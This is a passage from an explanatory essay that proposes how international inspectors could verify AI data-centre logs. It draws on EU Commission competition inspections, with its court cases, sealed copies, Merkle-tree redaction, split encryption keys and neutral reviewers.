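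In a chemical weapons inspection, the host operates the equipment. In a Commission inspection, the inspectors may themselves search the company's servers, cloud services, laptops and phones, including private devices that staff use for work. They may use their own forensic software to make exact copies of the data, including recovered data, and search those copies. The company may watch but not interfere. According to a paper published by the OECD, the Commission can copy documents but cannot seize the originals.

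The company's staff have to help inspectors, who can require them to run particular commands, block user accounts or disconnect a computer from the network. On request, the company must also show how its staff carried out these instructions, for example by providing log files. The same rule would work well at an AI facility. The host's engineers could extract the chosen blocks, so that no inspector touched a working system, and then hand over a record of every command they typed.

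The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2013) describes a raid that shows why such a record matters. An employee asked the IT department to divert emails sent to blocked accounts, and the Commission could not read those emails. Under the 2024 note, deleting or tampering with records may count as obstruction even if done negligently, and the Commission can fine the company up to 1% of its annual turnover.

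The inspectors may also copy a whole item when they have selected only part of it. If they select one email attachment, for example, they can copy the email with all its attachments and separate them later. The equivalent for logs would be copying the whole hour around a suspicious line, since a line about a failed job is hard to interpret without the lines before it.

Before the inspectors take any files away, the company reviews the ones they have provisionally selected. It can object that a file is unrelated to the investigation, contains sensitive personal data or is covered by legal professional privilege, the rule that protects confidential legal advice. The note gives no procedure for settling a privilege claim that the inspectors reject, and an agreement on AI would need one.

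The company then receives a copy of the final selection and signs a list of its contents, and the inspectors take two identical encrypted copies. The sample USB stick on the European Commission's *Inspections* page also contains a hash of the data set, which would let a company check that its copy is unchanged. Finally, the inspectors wipe all their own forensic storage so that no known technique could recover the data. The company has to wipe any hardware it lent the inspectors, because they return it unwiped.

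### Copying now and reading later

If a company has too many files to search in a few days, the Commission can put a copy of the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. It invites the company to attend when officials open the envelope and search the contents. It can also return the envelope unopened, or ask the company to keep it in a safe place until the inspectors come back on an announced visit. In 2013 the company received a duplicate of the sealed data, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, but the 2024 note does not include a promise to provide one.

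The leading case concerns Nexans, a maker of power cables. On the fourth and last day of an inspection, officials copied an employee's hard drive and took the data away, according to the law firm Stibbe. The dispute was over whether the Commission could copy data without first examining it and then examine it on its own premises, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-606/18 P / Judgment*. In 2020 the Court of Justice accepted this practice, and the Commission now has to repay extra costs that arise only from examining the data in Brussels.

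In a later case, the Commission inspected the drinks company Red Bull in March 2023 and continued the inspection in Brussels for a week in June and a month in late summer. In October 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the decision to inspect. The legal site LexBlog interprets the ruling as approving long reviews away from the company. Courthouse News quotes Eun Hye Kim, a competition law scholar at the University of Leeds, as saying that it can be read as an effort to normalise bulk copying. But the law firm Luther (2025) notes that the court said it could not, in that type of case, examine how the inspection was carried out. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the Commission may order such an inspection than that it carried out every step of this one lawfully.

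Red Bull also lost a case over the cost of those weeks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Antitrust investigations* (2026), the General Court decided that the company's lawyers would probably have attended anyway, so their fees were not an extra cost of moving to Brussels. The Commission repaid costs such as travel and accommodation, though. The law firm Mayer Brown's *What's Happening in Competition Dawn Raids Across Europe?* (2026) advises companies to prepare to pay most of the cost of continued inspections themselves. Weeks of supervised log review could be a serious burden for a small AI company, so an agreement should settle who pays.

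Courts also limit these powers. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national competition authorities may seize business emails without a court's prior permission (*Inspections by a competition authority*, 2026). National law must still set strict limits and provide for effective review by a court afterwards. An international inspectorate would have no such court above it unless the agreement created one.

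For that reason, rival governments would probably refuse to let a complete log leave the country, even in a sealed envelope. They might accept the Commission's other option, in which the company keeps the envelope and the inspectors return to search it.

### Blacking out part of a log

Under the Commission's procedure, a company marks its business secrets only after the Commission has the full document, and it prepares a censored version only if other parties later need to see it. For AI logs, the host could mask the copy that leaves the site and keep the full version there, as it could with a list of running jobs.

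Merkle trees make redaction practical because the host can hash each field of a line separately. Suppose a line in the job log gives the hour, server, job number, customer and job name. To hide the customer, the host hands over the other four fields, with the random value hashed into each, but only the hash of the customer's name. The inspectors can check the visible fields against the root they already hold, and the host cannot change the hidden name later. This is an inference from how Merkle trees work, and no agreement uses the method for inspections.

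A mask can still hide a violation. Suppose the inspectors draw the log block for 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. on 9 June. Servers 300 to 399 were running job 8812, and the host has masked the names of the customer and the job. The host declared that these servers were answering chatbot users, but their power readings show the steady rhythm of training. The manager says a contract forbids naming the customer, but the team leader suspects there is no customer.

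The team leader should record the dispute in the preliminary findings, as she would a refused photograph, and name the block and the masked fields. An official reading the entry months later would know which two fields to ask for. Because of its commitment, the host could not invent a customer in the meantime.

A neutral reviewer could settle some of these disputes before the team leaves. This suggestion is also an inference. The two sides would agree on a list of reviewers from other countries before the first inspection. At the site, the host would open the masked fields for the reviewer alone, on a computer with no network connection. The reviewer would check them against the hashes and answer one written question, such as whether the job served an outside customer. Only the answer would go into the report.

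The weak point is that the reviewer may know too little. A job name such as "Heron" doesn't show what the job does, so the reviewer may also need to see the contract or the job's settings. Both sides would also have to find someone who understands large AI systems and has no stake in the companies that build them.

Software could handle the simpler questions. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small sets of computers that both sides help secure. The inspectors provide and run the machines, while the host controls the room and limits what information leaves it. A program there could read the full log and report only whether the masked jobs add up to more chip-hours than the state declared. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for this purpose.

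### An encrypted drive in place of a sealed box

At a chemical plant, sensitive papers can stay on site in the jointly sealed container. The equivalent for logs would be an encrypted drive kept at the data centre, with the keys split between the two sides. This is an inference from the container and from the envelope that the Commission can leave with a company.

Each side would bring its own key to a computer that both had examined. The host's staff would encrypt the excerpt with the host's key, and the inspectors would encrypt the result with theirs. They would save the file on two drives, in case one failed, and seal both. Each side would then write down the hash of the encrypted file, and the host would keep or destroy the computer's own storage.

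The split keys mainly protect the host, because an inspector or a thief who took the drive could not read it. They do little to protect the inspectors, since the host already knows what its own log contains. The inspectors rely on the hash and the seal instead, but nothing stops the host from destroying the drives.

With one key each, either side can also prevent the drive from being opened, and a host could claim to have lost its key. The standard cryptographic remedy is to divide a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The host's state and the inspectorate could hold two shares each, and a neutral country the fifth. Neither side could then open the drive alone, but either could open it with the neutral country's help. The host would have to trust the neutral country a great deal, and the inspectors would still need the host to let them reach the drive.

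For opening excerpts, the agreement could copy the Commission's practice with seals. The Commission's inspectors make a written record when they attach a seal and another, noting its condition, when they remove it. Representatives of both sides should attend every opening, and an excerpt should be opened only for a later inspection, a query from headquarters about that excerpt, or a referral to the neutral reviewer.

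Baker and colleagues suggest that companies store sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if nobody finds a discrepancy. They also suggest keeping it in encrypted form in the data owner's own country. But inspectors who come every few years need older evidence. The two aims are compatible if different material has different time limits:

| Material | Where it stays | For how long | Basis |
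|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of every log block | With both sides | As long as the agreement lasts | Inferred |
| Users' questions and answers that nobody has picked for a check | With the company or the customer | Days | Proposed by Baker and colleagues |
| Job, access and training records not yet sampled | With the company | Until the next inspection ends | Inferred from the chemical rules on reviewing past years |
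| Excerpts that inspectors have checked | On the sealed drive | Until the following inspection ends without a dispute | Inferred from the jointly sealed container |
| Full versions of disputed redactions | On the sealed drive | Until both sides accept an answer | Inferred |

The short limit for users' data works only if inspectors choose their sample within days, which they could do remotely from the hashes. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs roughly 0.01% as much as running the model on it, so an operator could not easily object to the expense.

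If a fire destroys the drives, the host can still produce the original log, and the inspectors can check it against the hashes they hold. If the log is lost too, the inspectors should record the excerpt as missing and rely more on the meter readings for those hours, which they should already have stored elsewhere.
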